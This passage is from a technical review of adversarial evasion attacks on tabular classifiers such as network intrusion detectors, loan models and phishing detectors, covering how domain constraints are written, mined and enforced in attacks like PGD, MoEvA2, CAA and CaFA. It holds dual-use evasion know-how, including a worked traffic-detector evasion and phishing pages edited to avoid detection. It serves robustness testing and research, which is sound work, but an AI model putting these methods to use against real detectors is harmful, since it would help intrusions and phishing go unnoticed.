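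The search also moves towards combinations of values that real data never contain. He and colleagues measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together. A height of 190 cm or a weight of 45 kg is not very unusual, but a person with both is far from the rest of the data. On a table of criminal-justice records, 99% to 100% of PGD's results were outliers by this measure. Because the training data contain no such combinations, training has not corrected the model's answers for them, and a search for errors can easily end up there.

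An outlier can be valid, because real records are sometimes strange. A record can also look typical and still be impossible, for instance if its total byte count is off by a few bytes.

### How often the results are invalid

Grini and colleagues present their work as a study of connected devices such as cameras and sensors. Their filter rejected up to 80.3% of altered network records, but the records came from NSL-KDD, a general benchmark built from late-1990s traffic, so the figure is weak evidence about modern devices.

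The share of valid records depended on both the attack and the model. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, produced the fewest invalid records. PGD and two similar methods tend to change every feature, and Grini and colleagues consider them less suited to network data. When the attacks targeted a convolutional network instead of a simpler neural network, PGD and three other methods produced no valid records.

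Grini and colleagues also tested whether altered records made for the simpler network would fool other models. They report each attack's "severity" before and after filtering. Against a support vector machine, a standard classifier, PGD's severity fell from 53.8% to 1.7%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's fell only from 35.8% to 25.6%. In one case severity rose, from 35.4% to 44.1%. Filtering can't add successes, so the later figure must be a share of the surviving records rather than of all the records attacked. It is therefore not a valid success rate, which would count an input as a failure if the attack found nothing valid for it.

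Other researchers report violation rates that look similar, but these rates don't measure the same quantity because each depends on a different list of constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues, who learned their constraints from data, found violations in up to 82% of altered records. In the study that timed FENCE and TextFooler, none of PGD's results on botnet and malware data obeyed the constraints.

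Suppose PGD returns the impossible record (600, 10, 140) for every input. The violation rate is 0% if the rules require only positive whole numbers, but 100% if they also require the total to equal connections times bytes per connection. Adding a rule cannot lower the violation rate for a fixed set of results, so a low rate may just mean that there are few rules. Grini and colleagues' filter doesn't check arithmetic, so a fuller set of rules might well have rejected more than 80.3%.

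How the code applies a rule can matter as much as the rule. The text of the same paper describes rounding yes-or-no fields to the nearest whole number before the check, so a TCP value of 0.9 becomes 1 and the record can pass. The printed algorithm instead converts these fields and the protocol columns to integers, which in most programming languages turns 0.9 into 0. The record would then have no protocol and fail the check. Two testers who followed different parts of the paper could get very different rates from the same attack.

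A fair comparison would apply the same list of domain rules and the same rounding rule to results from the same dataset, model and distance limit. Even then, the share of results that satisfy the rules would measure how many are possible only if the list were nearly complete.

### What studies of tabular attacks check

Dyrmishi and colleagues' review covers 53 studies that propose attacks on models of tabular data. Of these, 22 came from database searches in early 2025, and 31 came from following citations and a manual search of Google Scholar. All 53 measured how often their attacks succeeded. 44 considered feasibility in some way, but far fewer addressed more specific questions about it.

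| What the study took into account | Studies out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of any kind | 44 |
| Valid types, ranges and categories | 38 |
| Features that the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relationships between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of constraint | 13 |
| Plausibility to a person or expert | 11 |
| Preservation of meaning | 6 |

Nearly half of the studies (25) did nothing to keep related features consistent. Distance limits were far more common than checks on meaning, and 34 studies included a distance measure in the attack's objective. The review also found public code for only 21 of the studies' 61 attacks, which makes it hard for others to test whether the results are valid.

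These counts probably make ordinary practice look better than it is. The review included only papers that introduced a new attack for tables, and anyone designing such an attack has a reason to think about what makes tables different. It left out studies that run existing attacks to measure a model's robustness, where a tester may just use PGD with its default settings.

The benchmark by He and colleagues compares attacks on how often they succeed and how subtle their changes are. It measures subtlety by the distance from the original, the share of features changed, the share of outliers and the amount of change relative to each feature's normal spread. DeepFool, an attack that moves towards the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it, did best overall. PGD often succeeded but made much larger changes. On a physics dataset with a simple linear model, both attacks succeeded every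 time, but PGD's results were about 86 times as far from the originals as DeepFool's.

Much of that gap comes from how the attacks use the perturbation limit, ε. PGD keeps pushing towards the limit even after it has fooled the model, so a tester could make its changes look subtler by lowering ε.

The benchmark's success rates can also mislead, because they apparently include records that the model had already got wrong. An attack that does nothing can therefore look both fairly successful and perfectly subtle. In one test on software data, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the records by an average distance of 0.0000 and still had a success rate of 19.25%. The model's accuracy on unaltered records was 80.75%, so its ordinary error rate was also 19.25%.

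A subtle change can still be invalid. For example, lowering the total in the traffic record by a single byte is very subtle but impossible.

### What the search is good for

Despite these problems, general-purpose search is often a sensible first test because it takes little compute and nobody has to write rules. A ten-step PGD attack, for example, needs only about ten gradient calculations per input. He et al. ran the same five attacks on data about wine, electricity prices, breast cancer and particle physics without consulting an expert in any of these fields.

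The tests are also easy to repeat. A tester can publish the code, the limit and the random seed, and someone else can run the same attack on a later model. The results still depend on the attack's settings. In the benchmark, one attack's success rate against one model fell from 100% to about 40% as the limit grew, because the steps had become too large. Using more, smaller steps fixed this.

The strongest argument for general-purpose search is that it can find weaknesses no expert thought to list. A rule writer who believes that only padding is safe will test only padding. PGD is not restricted in this way, and even its impossible results can be informative. The record (600, 10, 140) could never occur, but the direction of the change shows that the detector treats large connections as a sign of harmless traffic. A tester who notices this can look for a way to make connections larger without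 sending more data. Using fewer connections does this and produces the valid evasion (1000, 4, 250), which the padding rule could never reach.

Turning an impossible record into a real attack takes some knowledge of networks, but much less than writing a full set of rules in advance, because the expert examines one suspicious direction instead of listing every safe change. Some directions won't yield a real attack, for example when the model is sensitive to a borrower's age, which the borrower can't change. A tester can discard many of these quickly by checking which features an attacker controls.

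Some results may not need repair. The Carlini–Wagner attack still had a severity of 31.4% against a random forest after Grini and colleagues applied their filter, down from 39.2% before. Records that pass the filter are good candidates for someone to try to rebuild as real traffic, though passing doesn't prove that they are real evasions.

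## General-purpose search with constraints supplied by the user

PGD produced the impossible traffic record (600, 10, 140) because it was given no rule linking total bytes to connections. One compromise is to keep the general-purpose search and give it the field's rules. A network engineer supplies a = bc (total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection), a lender supplies the instalment formula, and the same code attacks both systems.

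Simonetto and colleagues describe their framework as the first generic one for attacks under domain constraints. They contrast it with attacks like FENCE, whose code is so closely tied to botnet data that reusing it elsewhere requires major changes. With their framework, the user only has to specify the constraints.

### A language for constraints

The user writes each constraint as a comparison between two numerical expressions, using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. An expression can contain constants, features, the values features had before the attack, and the four arithmetic operations. The user can join comparisons with "and" and "or", or require a feature to take a value from a list.

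The user can write many domain rules as numerical constraints on an input's features. For example, "if an address contains 'http', it must contain a slash" becomes "the count of 'http' is 0, or the count of slashes is above 0". A constraint can also refer to the input's original values, which lets the user limit the direction of a change. If b₀ is the original number of connections and b is the new number, b ≥ b₀ means that the attacker may add connections but not remove any.

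The framework then turns each constraint into a penalty, which is 0 when a record obeys the constraint and grows with the size of the violation.

| Constraint | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p = q | The gap between p and q | (400, 10, 100) breaks a = bc by 600 |
| p ≤ q | p − q if that is positive, otherwise 0 | 12 open accounts out of 10 in total: 2 |
| p is on a list | The gap to the nearest value on the list | A 40-month loan, where only 36 and 60 exist: 4 |
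| A and B | The two penalties added together | Both loan errors above: 6 |
| A or B | The smaller of the two penalties | 0 if either condition holds |

The total penalty adds errors measured in different units. Unless the user rescales them, an error of 600 bytes counts 150 times as much as an error of four months, regardless of which matters more in practice.

### Repairing the impossible traffic record

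An attack could also ignore the constraints during the search and repair the result afterwards. In the record (400, 10, 100), the total must equal the product of the other two numbers, and several repairs would achieve this.

| What the repair changes | Result | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | (1000, 10, 100) | 5 | The original record, which sets off the alarm |
| Bytes per connection | (400, 10, 40) | 2 | Sets off the alarm |
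| Connections | (400, 4, 100) | −1 | Escapes, but sends 400 bytes instead of 1,000 |
| A little of each | (640, 8, 80) | 2.4 | Sets off the alarm |

The last row is the record a solver would return if it searched for the closest whole-number record that obeys the rule, measuring each change as a share of the original value. The solver uses no information about the detector, so its search doesn't favor records that escape detection.

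Simonetto and colleagues paired PGD with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. On botnet traffic, PGD fooled a neural network with every record. Gurobi then made every record obey the constraints, but none of the repaired records fooled the network. For loan applications, Gurobi found a repair within the distance limit in only 2.43% of cases, and none of those fooled the model either.

Even a simple repair can undo an attack. AURORA, a testing tool by Silva and colleagues, can round numbers to integers where necessary and set the highest value in each group of category columns to 1 and the rest to 0. If PGD has changed a TCP record to 0.7 for TCP and 0.3 for UDP, this repair turns it back into an ordinary TCP record. The repair doesn't cover relationships between numerical features, so it would leave (400, 10, 100) unchanged.

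The repair that changes the number of connections evades detection but leaves 600 bytes behind, so an input can satisfy the constraints without keeping its original meaning.

In this example the user can fix that by adding the constraint a ≥ 1000, which gives (400, 4, 100) a penalty of 600. This works because the attacker's goal is a number in the record. It is much harder to write a formula over a program's file size and imported functions that guarantees the program still steals passwords.

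### Gradient search with penalties

C-PGD, the first of Simonetto and colleagues' two attacks, takes the constraints into account at every step. It looks for the change δ, within the distance limit, that maximises

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ)

where h is the model, l measures its error on the correct label y, and each ωᵢ is a constraint. The attack follows the slope of this whole expression, so like PGD it needs full access to the model.

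Following a slope rarely makes two quantities exactly equal. Suppose PGD attacks the traffic detector, subtracting the penalty for breaking a = bc, and changes each number in steps of 20% of its original value. The first step gives (800, 10, 120), which breaks the rule by 400. The penalty now outweighs the detector's score, so the next step raises the total and lowers the other two numbers, giving (1000, 8, 100). This breaks the rule by 200 in the other direction, and the next step returns to (800, 10, 120). The attack alternates indefinitely between these two impossible records, and both set off the alarm.

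C-PGD uses gradients only for convex penalties, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. The penalty for the constraint a = bc isn't convex because it multiplies two features, so C-PGD handles such constraints with a repair function that runs after each step.

### Genetic search with three objectives

MoEvA2, the other attack, treats the model's score for the original class, the distance from the original input and the total penalty for violating constraints as three separate quantities to minimise. It needs only the model's probability scores, not gradients, so it also works on random forests.

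The search starts with many copies of the original record because the original obeys every constraint. It favours keeping a record unless another is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. A record that breaks a constraint can therefore survive because it fools the model well.

This helps in the traffic example. Suppose the population contains (400, 4, 100), which sends too little data, and (1000, 10, 250), which is impossible. MoEvA2 combines records by swapping a run of neighbouring values between them. If it swaps the middle value, one child is (1000, 4, 250), the valid evasion that neither the padding rule nor PGD could reach. The other child is (400, 10, 100), which is impossible.

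Simonetto and colleagues tested both attacks on four datasets. The table gives the share of inputs for which each attack found a record that fooled the model, obeyed the written constraints and stayed within the distance limit. The comparison attack, which ignores constraints, was PGD for neural networks and a method adapted to trees for random forests.

| Data and model | Ignoring constraints | C-PGD | MoEvA2 |
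|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 0% | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loans, random forest | 0% | Needs gradients | 41.51% |
| Botnet traffic, random forest | 0% | Needs gradients | 5.41% |
| Windows malware, random forest | 0% | Needs gradients | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 8.50% | Needs gradients | 31.89% |

C-PGD rarely produced a record that both obeyed the constraints and fooled the model. On loans, it obeyed the constraints for 62% of applications and fooled the model for 22%, but did both with a single record for fewer than 10%. On botnet traffic, it never satisfied the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 360 constraints, because the gradients of those constraints can point in opposing directions.

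On botnet traffic, MoEvA2's success rate rose from 12.92% of records after 100 generations to 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 generations, which was enough for the loan data, would have badly overestimated the botnet detector's robustness.

The malware result needs more caution than the others. The model read 24,222 features, but Simonetto and colleagues wrote only seven constraints relating them, along with a list of 88 features that the attack couldn't change. One constraint requires that the number of imported functions marked as present not exceed the total import count. A list of features can easily satisfy all seven without corresponding to any working program, so the 39.30% success rate relies on a weak test of validity.

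### Gradient search first, then genetic search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improves the gradient attack and combines it with the genetic one. The improved gradient attack, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls, keeps some momentum from the previous step, and runs from both the original record and a random starting point. After every step, it also makes the features satisfy each equation again by recomputing the feature on the left from the expression on the right.

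The way the user writes an equation therefore affects the attack. If the user writes a = bc, the repair recomputes the total, so an attempted move to (800, 10, 120) becomes (1200, 10, 120). This scores 6, and further steps raise the score. The general search is now doing the same thing as the padding attack and fails for the same reason. If the user writes c = a/b instead, the same move becomes (800, 10, 80), which scores 4, and the score keeps falling until the search reaches its distance limit.

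The random starting point can get around this problem. The search still never changes the number of connections, but a run that happens to start with four connections escapes as soon as the repair makes the record consistent. That record may still show too little data being sent.

Repairing a record during the search is more useful than repairing it at the end, because the next step starts from a record that already obeys the equation. Removing this repair step from CAPGD made a clear difference only on the loan data, where one model's accuracy under attack was 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it.

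The combined method, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), runs CAPGD on every input and then runs MoEvA2 on those where CAPGD failed. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested it on five neural-network designs for tabular data, using three of the earlier datasets and a set of intensive-care patient records. The table shows the range of accuracy across the five designs. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and an invalid result counts as a failed attack.

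| Data | Accuracy before | After CAPGD | After MoEvA2 | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 10.9–72.6% | 17.5–58.2% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Loans | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% | 0.8–55.4% | 0–53.6% |
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 0–95.3% | 0–95.3% |
| Intensive care | 72.3–79.7% | 10.2–65.1% | 13.9–68.8% | 5.3–63.8% |

Running times, in seconds, varied by dataset too.

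| Data | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 1–8 | 70–165 | 17–73 |
| Loans | 1–5 | 49–124 | 10–83 |
| Botnet traffic | 4–9 | 98–157 | 110–182 |
| Intensive care | 2–5 | 48–77 | 25–59 |

CAA saves time when its gradient attack, CAPGD, handles the easy cases. On one loan model, CAA took 10 seconds, while MoEvA2 alone took 50. On botnet traffic, CAPGD found nothing, so running it first only added to the running time. CAA was the strongest attack or tied for strongest in 19 of the 20 combinations of data and model. In the other, which used a loan model, a slower graph search did 0.6 percentage points better. On one of the intensive-care models, that graph search took 10,472 seconds and CAA took 25.

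To find out why botnet traffic was so hard to attack, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy ran CAPGD with only some of the dataset's constraints. One equation was enough to stop the attack completely. It requires two sums, which involve 90 features between them, to give the same total of sent packets. Large numbers of simple constraints also hindered the attack. The dataset has 324 rules that one statistic can't exceed another. One model's accuracy under attack was 43% with a random tenth of these rules, 84.5% with half of them and 95.3% with all of them.

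Accuracy under attack could easily mislead someone who wants to know which model is safe, because it can depend on how long the search runs. After 100 generations of genetic search, the botnet model RLN still had an accuracy of 94.0%, about the same as the 95.3% of another model, STG. After 1,000 generations, RLN had fallen to 0%, while STG was unchanged. STG may be more robust, or breaking it may take a longer or different search.

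A larger distance limit or a longer search sometimes made the attack weaker. When the distance limit on the loan data rose from 1 to 5, one model's accuracy under attack went up from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does, so a perfect search could not have done worse. Longer genetic searches also lost some successful attacks on another loan model, apparently because the algorithm discarded valid evasions while balancing its three objectives. A population ten times larger fixed this but took 3.4 times as long. Saving each valid evasion as soon as it appears would presumably take less computation.

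The search method seems to transfer well to other kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAPGD and CAA to test large pretrained models for tabular data, which are quite different from the models these attacks were designed for.

### Searching through changes the user trusts

Users can also supply domain knowledge by listing safe changes instead of constraints. *URET* (Eykholt, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM toolkit that treats each version of an input as a point on a graph and each change as a link to another version. The toolkit includes changes for common data types, such as replacing a category or editing a string. Users can add their own changes and write functions that recompute dependent features after each change.

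For the traffic detector, a user could define one change as "send the same bytes over a different number of connections". A single such change turns (1000, 10, 100) into (1000, 4, 250). If the user defined only padding as a change, the toolkit would fail in the same way as the padding attack.

Eykholt and colleagues tested URET on three kinds of data:

- On mortgage applications, its most thorough search reversed the decisions of three out of five models every time, usually with one change. It took between 0.007 and 1.5 seconds per application. Success was 92% and 58% on the other two models.
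- On a detector of machine-generated domain names, which some malware uses to find its control server, it succeeded 85% of the time with at most three edits to the name.
- On Windows malware, it found evasions for 38 of 93 programs, using six kinds of edit that earlier researchers had treated as safe.

The toolkit's inputs are valid only by the user's definition, as Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge, and two of these definitions look doubtful. In the mortgage test, the search could change the applicant's age, gender and race. A model that reverses its decision when only the race changes has a serious fault, but applicants can't change their race to exploit it, whereas a phisher can shorten an address. In the domain-name test, changing "lfjx.com" to "lfjz.com" gives a valid name, but the malware won't contact it unless the attacker also changes the program that generates the names.

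Eykholt and colleagues also used PGD to choose target features for the domain names, then searched for edits that moved a real name towards them. The success rate fell from 85% to 56%, and the average time rose from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that no real name could match some of PGD's targets. This is the same difficulty as repairing an impossible traffic record, except that here the search edits a real object.

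*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) describes TCGE, an algorithm that takes an existing attack and applies as much of its change as possible without breaking a constraint. The paper reports that TCGE works with several white-box and black-box attacks in four fields, guarantees valid results and adds little running time. The guarantee can cover only the constraints given to TCGE.

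An algorithm of this kind also has to change related features together. If it only shrank PGD's change to the traffic total, it would have to shrink it to zero, because changing the total alone violates the constraint a = bc.

### One change for many records

The attacks above compute a new change for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input, so each attack is much faster once the attacker has found it. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) search for universal perturbations that obey constraints.

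Their method gives every constraint its own weight for each training record and raises the weight while the record keeps breaking that constraint. For a single record, the part of the objective that deals with constraints is

½‖δ‖² + Σ λⱼζⱼ + ½ Σ ρⱼζⱼ²

Here ζⱼ measures how far the record is from satisfying constraint j, with an adjustment for constraints it already satisfies by a comfortable margin. The weights λⱼ and ρⱼ increase while the constraint remains violated. Similar terms push the record towards misclassification. Adjusting the weights avoids choosing one fixed balance between causing misclassification and satisfying the constraints, but every constraint must have a gradient.

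A fixed change suits some constraints much better than others. If a total must equal the sum of two parts, adding 5 to one part and 5 to the total keeps every record consistent. If the total must equal a product, a change that works for one record can fail for another. For records that list total bytes, connections and bytes per connection, adding (0, −6, 150) turns (1000, 10, 100) into the valid evasion (1000, 4, 250). The same change turns (1500, 10, 150) into (1500, 4, 300), which is impossible because four connections of 300 bytes total only 1,200 bytes.

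This may partly explain why the universal attack succeeded on only 2.9% of unseen loan records, since the loan data have several non-linear constraints. It did much better on traffic from medical devices (75.4%) and on a general network dataset (58.3%). On all five datasets it beat ConAML, an earlier universal attack that handles only linear constraints, and it ran at least 45 times faster.

These universal attacks started from normal records and made the model misclassify them, so on network data a successful attack causes a false alarm rather than hiding an intrusion. For the two water plants in the study, the only constraint was one that Nishad and colleagues had learned from data, so those results are weak evidence of whether a real plant could produce the altered readings.

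Nishad and colleagues also made a version that computes a separate change for each record, and compared it with MoEvA2. With a small search budget, their version succeeded on 45.2% of loan records and MoEvA2 on 19.4%. When MoEvA2 had a population ten times larger and both attacks ran for more steps, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% and their version on 56.6%, but each MoEvA2 step took about six times as long. On the other four datasets, the larger budget brought the two attacks' success rates within about one percentage point of each other.

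### Comparing the ways to enforce constraints

| Method | What it guarantees | Speed | Constraints it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing until a final check rejects records that break a rule | Seconds per run with gradients, often a minute or more with genetic search | Any formula in the language, though gradient versions need slopes or a repair step |
| Repair by a solver | A repaired record obeys the listed constraints but may no longer fool the model | Depends on the solver, which may find no repair within the limit | Whatever the solver accepts |
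| Safe changes only | Every result is valid if every change, and every combination of changes, is safe | From milliseconds to over 20 seconds per input in URET's tests | Anything a person can write as an edit, including edits to programs |

Penalties are probably the best starting point for tables with many numerical rules. They let a search pass through impossible records on the way to a valid one, as MoEvA2 does when it combines two unusable traffic records. Safe changes suit objects like programs, whose function is hard to express as a formula, but a search limited to them can miss evasions reachable only through an invalid version.

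Solvers work better as part of an attack than as a last step. CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues that learns its constraints from data, uses a solver as part of its attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) explains that the solver checks each altered row and adjusts certain features if needed to make the row comply with the constraints.

Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, repair records without a solver. They alternate PGD steps with corrections from a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noisy data back into realistic data. Each correction also uses the gradient of the constraint penalty. The method can handle non-linear equations, but if a record starts too far from real data, the corrections may end at a point that still violates the constraints.

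### What the user still has to write

These tools can enforce only the rules they are given. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 14 studies of tabular attacks in which researchers wrote constraints by hand from knowledge of the field.

*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), written in partnership with a Luxembourg bank, explains where constraints come from. Some describe the real object, such as the rule that a transaction amount must be positive. Others result from how engineers compute the features. For example, if the features include a customer's smallest and average transaction amounts, the smallest can't exceed the average.

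An engineer or a current coding agent could probably find most constraints on the features by reading the code that computes them. Constraints on the real object that the features describe are harder to find because they may not appear in the code. For medical claims, the code might show that a line's charge equals units times price, but it probably wouldn't show which procedures make sense for a patient with a broken wrist.

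The user also has to decide which features the attacker controls and what the attacker needs to achieve. Restricting the attacker too much can hide a real weakness. For the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues included a rule that the attacker can't reduce the number of connections. If a user applied that rule to the traffic detector, b could never fall below 10, and even an exhaustive search would miss the evasion that uses four connections.

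Checking the constraints against real data wouldn't reveal a mistaken rule about what an attacker can change. Such a rule compares a record before and after the attacker alters it, and ordinary data contain only one version of each record. Real data can expose a false rule about what traffic looks like, because some records will break it.

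## Learning the constraints from data

A tester may have thousands of real records from an unfamiliar field but no expert to write the constraints. Every true rule of the field holds in real records, so a program can search for rules that hold throughout the data and pass them to an attack in place of hand-written ones. But a combination of values can be missing from the data either because it is impossible or because nobody happened to record it.

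### Valiant's algorithm

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form, then goes through the real records one by one and deletes any rule that a record breaks. The remaining rules hold for all the data.

Each rule is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Suppose network records contain only a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH for remote login, DNS for looking up addresses, or NTP for setting clocks). The data contain SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is SSH" is rejected because DNS over UDP breaks it. The rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" is kept because all four combinations satisfy it, and it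 correctly excludes SSH over UDP.

The user chooses how many values a rule may list for each feature. With a limit of two, the algorithm learns the surviving rule above and a similar one that excludes NTP over TCP. With a limit of one, only six rules are possible and the data rule out all six, so SSH over UDP would pass. Sheatsley and colleagues proved that a limit of one gives the most permissive rules, and they chose it to model the least constrained attacker.

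At the other extreme, a rule may list all of a feature's values except one. Each of these rules forbids one combination of values, and the algorithm keeps the rule unless that combination occurs in the data. It therefore forbids every combination that isn't in the data. This works in the example, which has only six combinations. But ten features with six values each have about 60 million combinations, and 10,000 records cover fewer than 0.02% of them. The rules would reject any new record that didn't exactly match an old one.

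The algorithm works only with categories, so Sheatsley and colleagues divided each numerical feature into ranges. The rules can't distinguish between values in the same range. Ten connections of 100 bytes must total 1,000 bytes, but if one range covers 901 to 1,000, the rules treat a total of 950 the same way as 1,000.

The running time grows linearly with the number of records but exponentially with the number of features. To keep it manageable, Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD, the benchmark of network connections, from 41 features to 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Learning then took three minutes and produced 5,330 rules. On a phishing dataset with ten features, it took seven seconds and produced 1,995 rules.

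Only 1.7% of new network records and 0.45% of new phishing records broke any of the rules learned from the training data alone. Some rules matched what experts know about networks, such as that a rejected connection carries no data. Another described failed connections to one service spread over many destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from attackers probing a network. That rule reflects how the attackers in this dataset behaved, so other traffic could break it.

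Sheatsley and colleagues also used data to decide whether an altered attack was still malicious. They required each feature to stay within the range seen for that kind of attack. This is a weak test of semantic integrity because it checks the features separately. In the earlier traffic example, the record (400, 4, 100) lists total bytes, connections and bytes per connection. It leaves 600 bytes of stolen data behind, but it would still pass if other thefts in the data were that small.

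### Denial constraints

A denial constraint lists conditions that must not all be true together. In one bank's marketing records, for example, a client whom the bank never contacted before has no earlier campaign outcome. The constraint is

not (earlier contacts = 0 and earlier outcome ≠ unknown)

CaFA, Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, finds such constraints with the program FastADC. To save time, they restrict it to comparing the same feature in two records. The bank rule can then take the form "client A can't have the same number of earlier contacts as client B but a different earlier outcome". If the bank never contacted B, this is the original rule. If the bank contacted B twice and B said yes, the constraint is false, because other clients may have said no after two contacts. CaFA therefore chooses the comparison records that the real data agree with best.

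Comparisons of this kind can partly capture arithmetic. In the traffic example, total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection, so a record that matches or exceeds another in both connections and bytes per connection cannot have a smaller total. With (1000, 10, 100) as the comparison record, this constraint rejects PGD's impossible result, (600, 10, 140). But it doesn't apply to records with fewer than ten connections, so it accepts (400, 9, 100), which is also impossible. More comparison records would catch some of these cases but make the list much longer.

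Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule after a single counterexample, so one mistyped record can remove a true rule. FastADC can keep a constraint even if up to 1% of the data violate it. This tolerance protects true rules from bad records, but it lets in false rules that have rare exceptions.

### Why completeness and soundness pull apart

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured completeness as the share of unseen real records that satisfied every constraint. They measured soundness as the share of rule-breaking records that the learned constraints rejected. To make these records, they altered real ones to break one rule at a time, using four rules for the bank data that two of them had published earlier.

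| Constraints on the bank data | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's rules | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Adding a constraint can only make a set reject more records. Rejecting more impossible records raises soundness, but rejecting more real ones lowers completeness. Even very accurate constraints reject many real records when there are enough of them. If each of 5,000 constraints rejected one real record in 40,000, and the errors rarely overlapped, the whole set would reject about 12% of real records, which is roughly the share the medium set rejected.

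Valiant's rules scored low on soundness partly because Ben-Tov and colleagues used the most permissive setting. Stricter settings would have taken too long to run, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method could do with more computing power.

The soundness test covers only four ways of breaking a record, so a score of 75.1% doesn't mean that 75.1% of the records that pass are possible. Two of the four reference rules are also doubtful. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old, and the other requires every client with an administrative job to have a secondary education. Nearly all the bank's records obey both rules, but a married student of 40 could exist, and a set of constraints that rejects such a record scores higher on this test.

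Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the medium set because it had the highest F1 score, 81.2%, where F1 combines completeness (c) and soundness (s) as 2cs/(c + s). The medium set is a reasonable compromise for comparing attacks, but it is less useful for drawing conclusions about a model. A tester needs sound constraints to interpret a successful attack and complete ones to interpret a failed attack, so using two sets might work better. An evasion that satisfies the large set is a promising candidate to rebuild as a real object, while a thorough search that fails under the small set is more reassuring than one that fails under the medium set.

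### Mining, perturbing and repairing

In the first of its three stages, CaFA mines constraints, ranks them by how short they are and how well the data support them, and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

CaFA then alters a record with TabPGD, a version of PGD adapted to tables. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range, so that age and account balance move by comparable amounts. It rounds whole-number features and changes a category only by switching it completely to another. Numerical features can move by at most a thirtieth of their range. After each successful run, CaFA freezes the feature that contributed least and tries again, so that the final record differs from the original in as few features as possible.

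In the last stage, a solver called Z3 repairs any record that violates the mined constraints. CaFA frees the features whose current values satisfy the fewest constraints, and the solver assigns them new values. CaFA searches for the smallest number of freed features that makes a repair possible, up to half of all features. For example, if the attack gave a client with no earlier contacts a successful earlier outcome, the solver could change the outcome back to unknown or raise the number of contacts above zero. Changing the outcome back could undo the attack, since that value may be what fooled the model, and the solver doesn't use the model's prediction when it chooses a repair.

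Repairs undo many evasions. On the bank data, 78% of the altered records evaded a neural network before repair, but only 16% both evaded it and satisfied the constraints. After repair, 45% still evaded the network, and 27% both evaded it and satisfied the constraints.

The table gives each attack's valid success rate, with validity judged by the mined denial constraints. C-PGD and MoEvA2 are the gradient and genetic attacks described earlier, and here they use the same mined constraints.

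| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| CaFA without freezing features | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| C-PGD | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| PGD, then the solver | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |

CaFA beat MoEvA2 by 12 to 18 percentage points here, and by 5 to 13 points on TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the settings for the rival attacks, and different settings might have narrowed the gap.

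These rates also depend heavily on the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues varied the number of denial constraints on the bank data while keeping the attack and the model the same. CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% with a constraint set whose F1 score was 13% to about 30% with one whose F1 score was 80%.

### A test on eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared five attacks on the 11 real phishing pages that the detector had caught. They tried to edit each page to match its altered list of features. For one page, the list required a "mailto" command and an address with one more character and one fewer digit. They put the command in a part of the script that never runs. The edited page looked and worked as before, and the detector did not flag it.

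| Attack | Pages rebuilt that evaded the detector |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0 of 11 |
| PGD with Valiant's rules | 2 of 11 |
| TabPGD | 3 of 11 |
| TabPGD, changing few features | 6 of 11 |
| The same, with mined denial constraints (full CaFA) | 6 of 11 |

CaFA succeeded on about 55% of the pages, but the mined constraints didn't contribute to this. Its whole improvement over PGD came from respecting each feature's type and changing few features.

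With only 11 pages, the 95% confidence interval for CaFA's success rate runs from about 23% to 83%. The difference between zero and six successes is unlikely to be chance, but the tie between the last two versions is weak evidence that mined constraints are useless. If the constraints had raised the true rate to 75%, there would still be six or fewer successes in 11 attempts about one time in nine. The attack's designers also edited the pages by hand themselves, and an experienced web developer might have rebuilt more of them.

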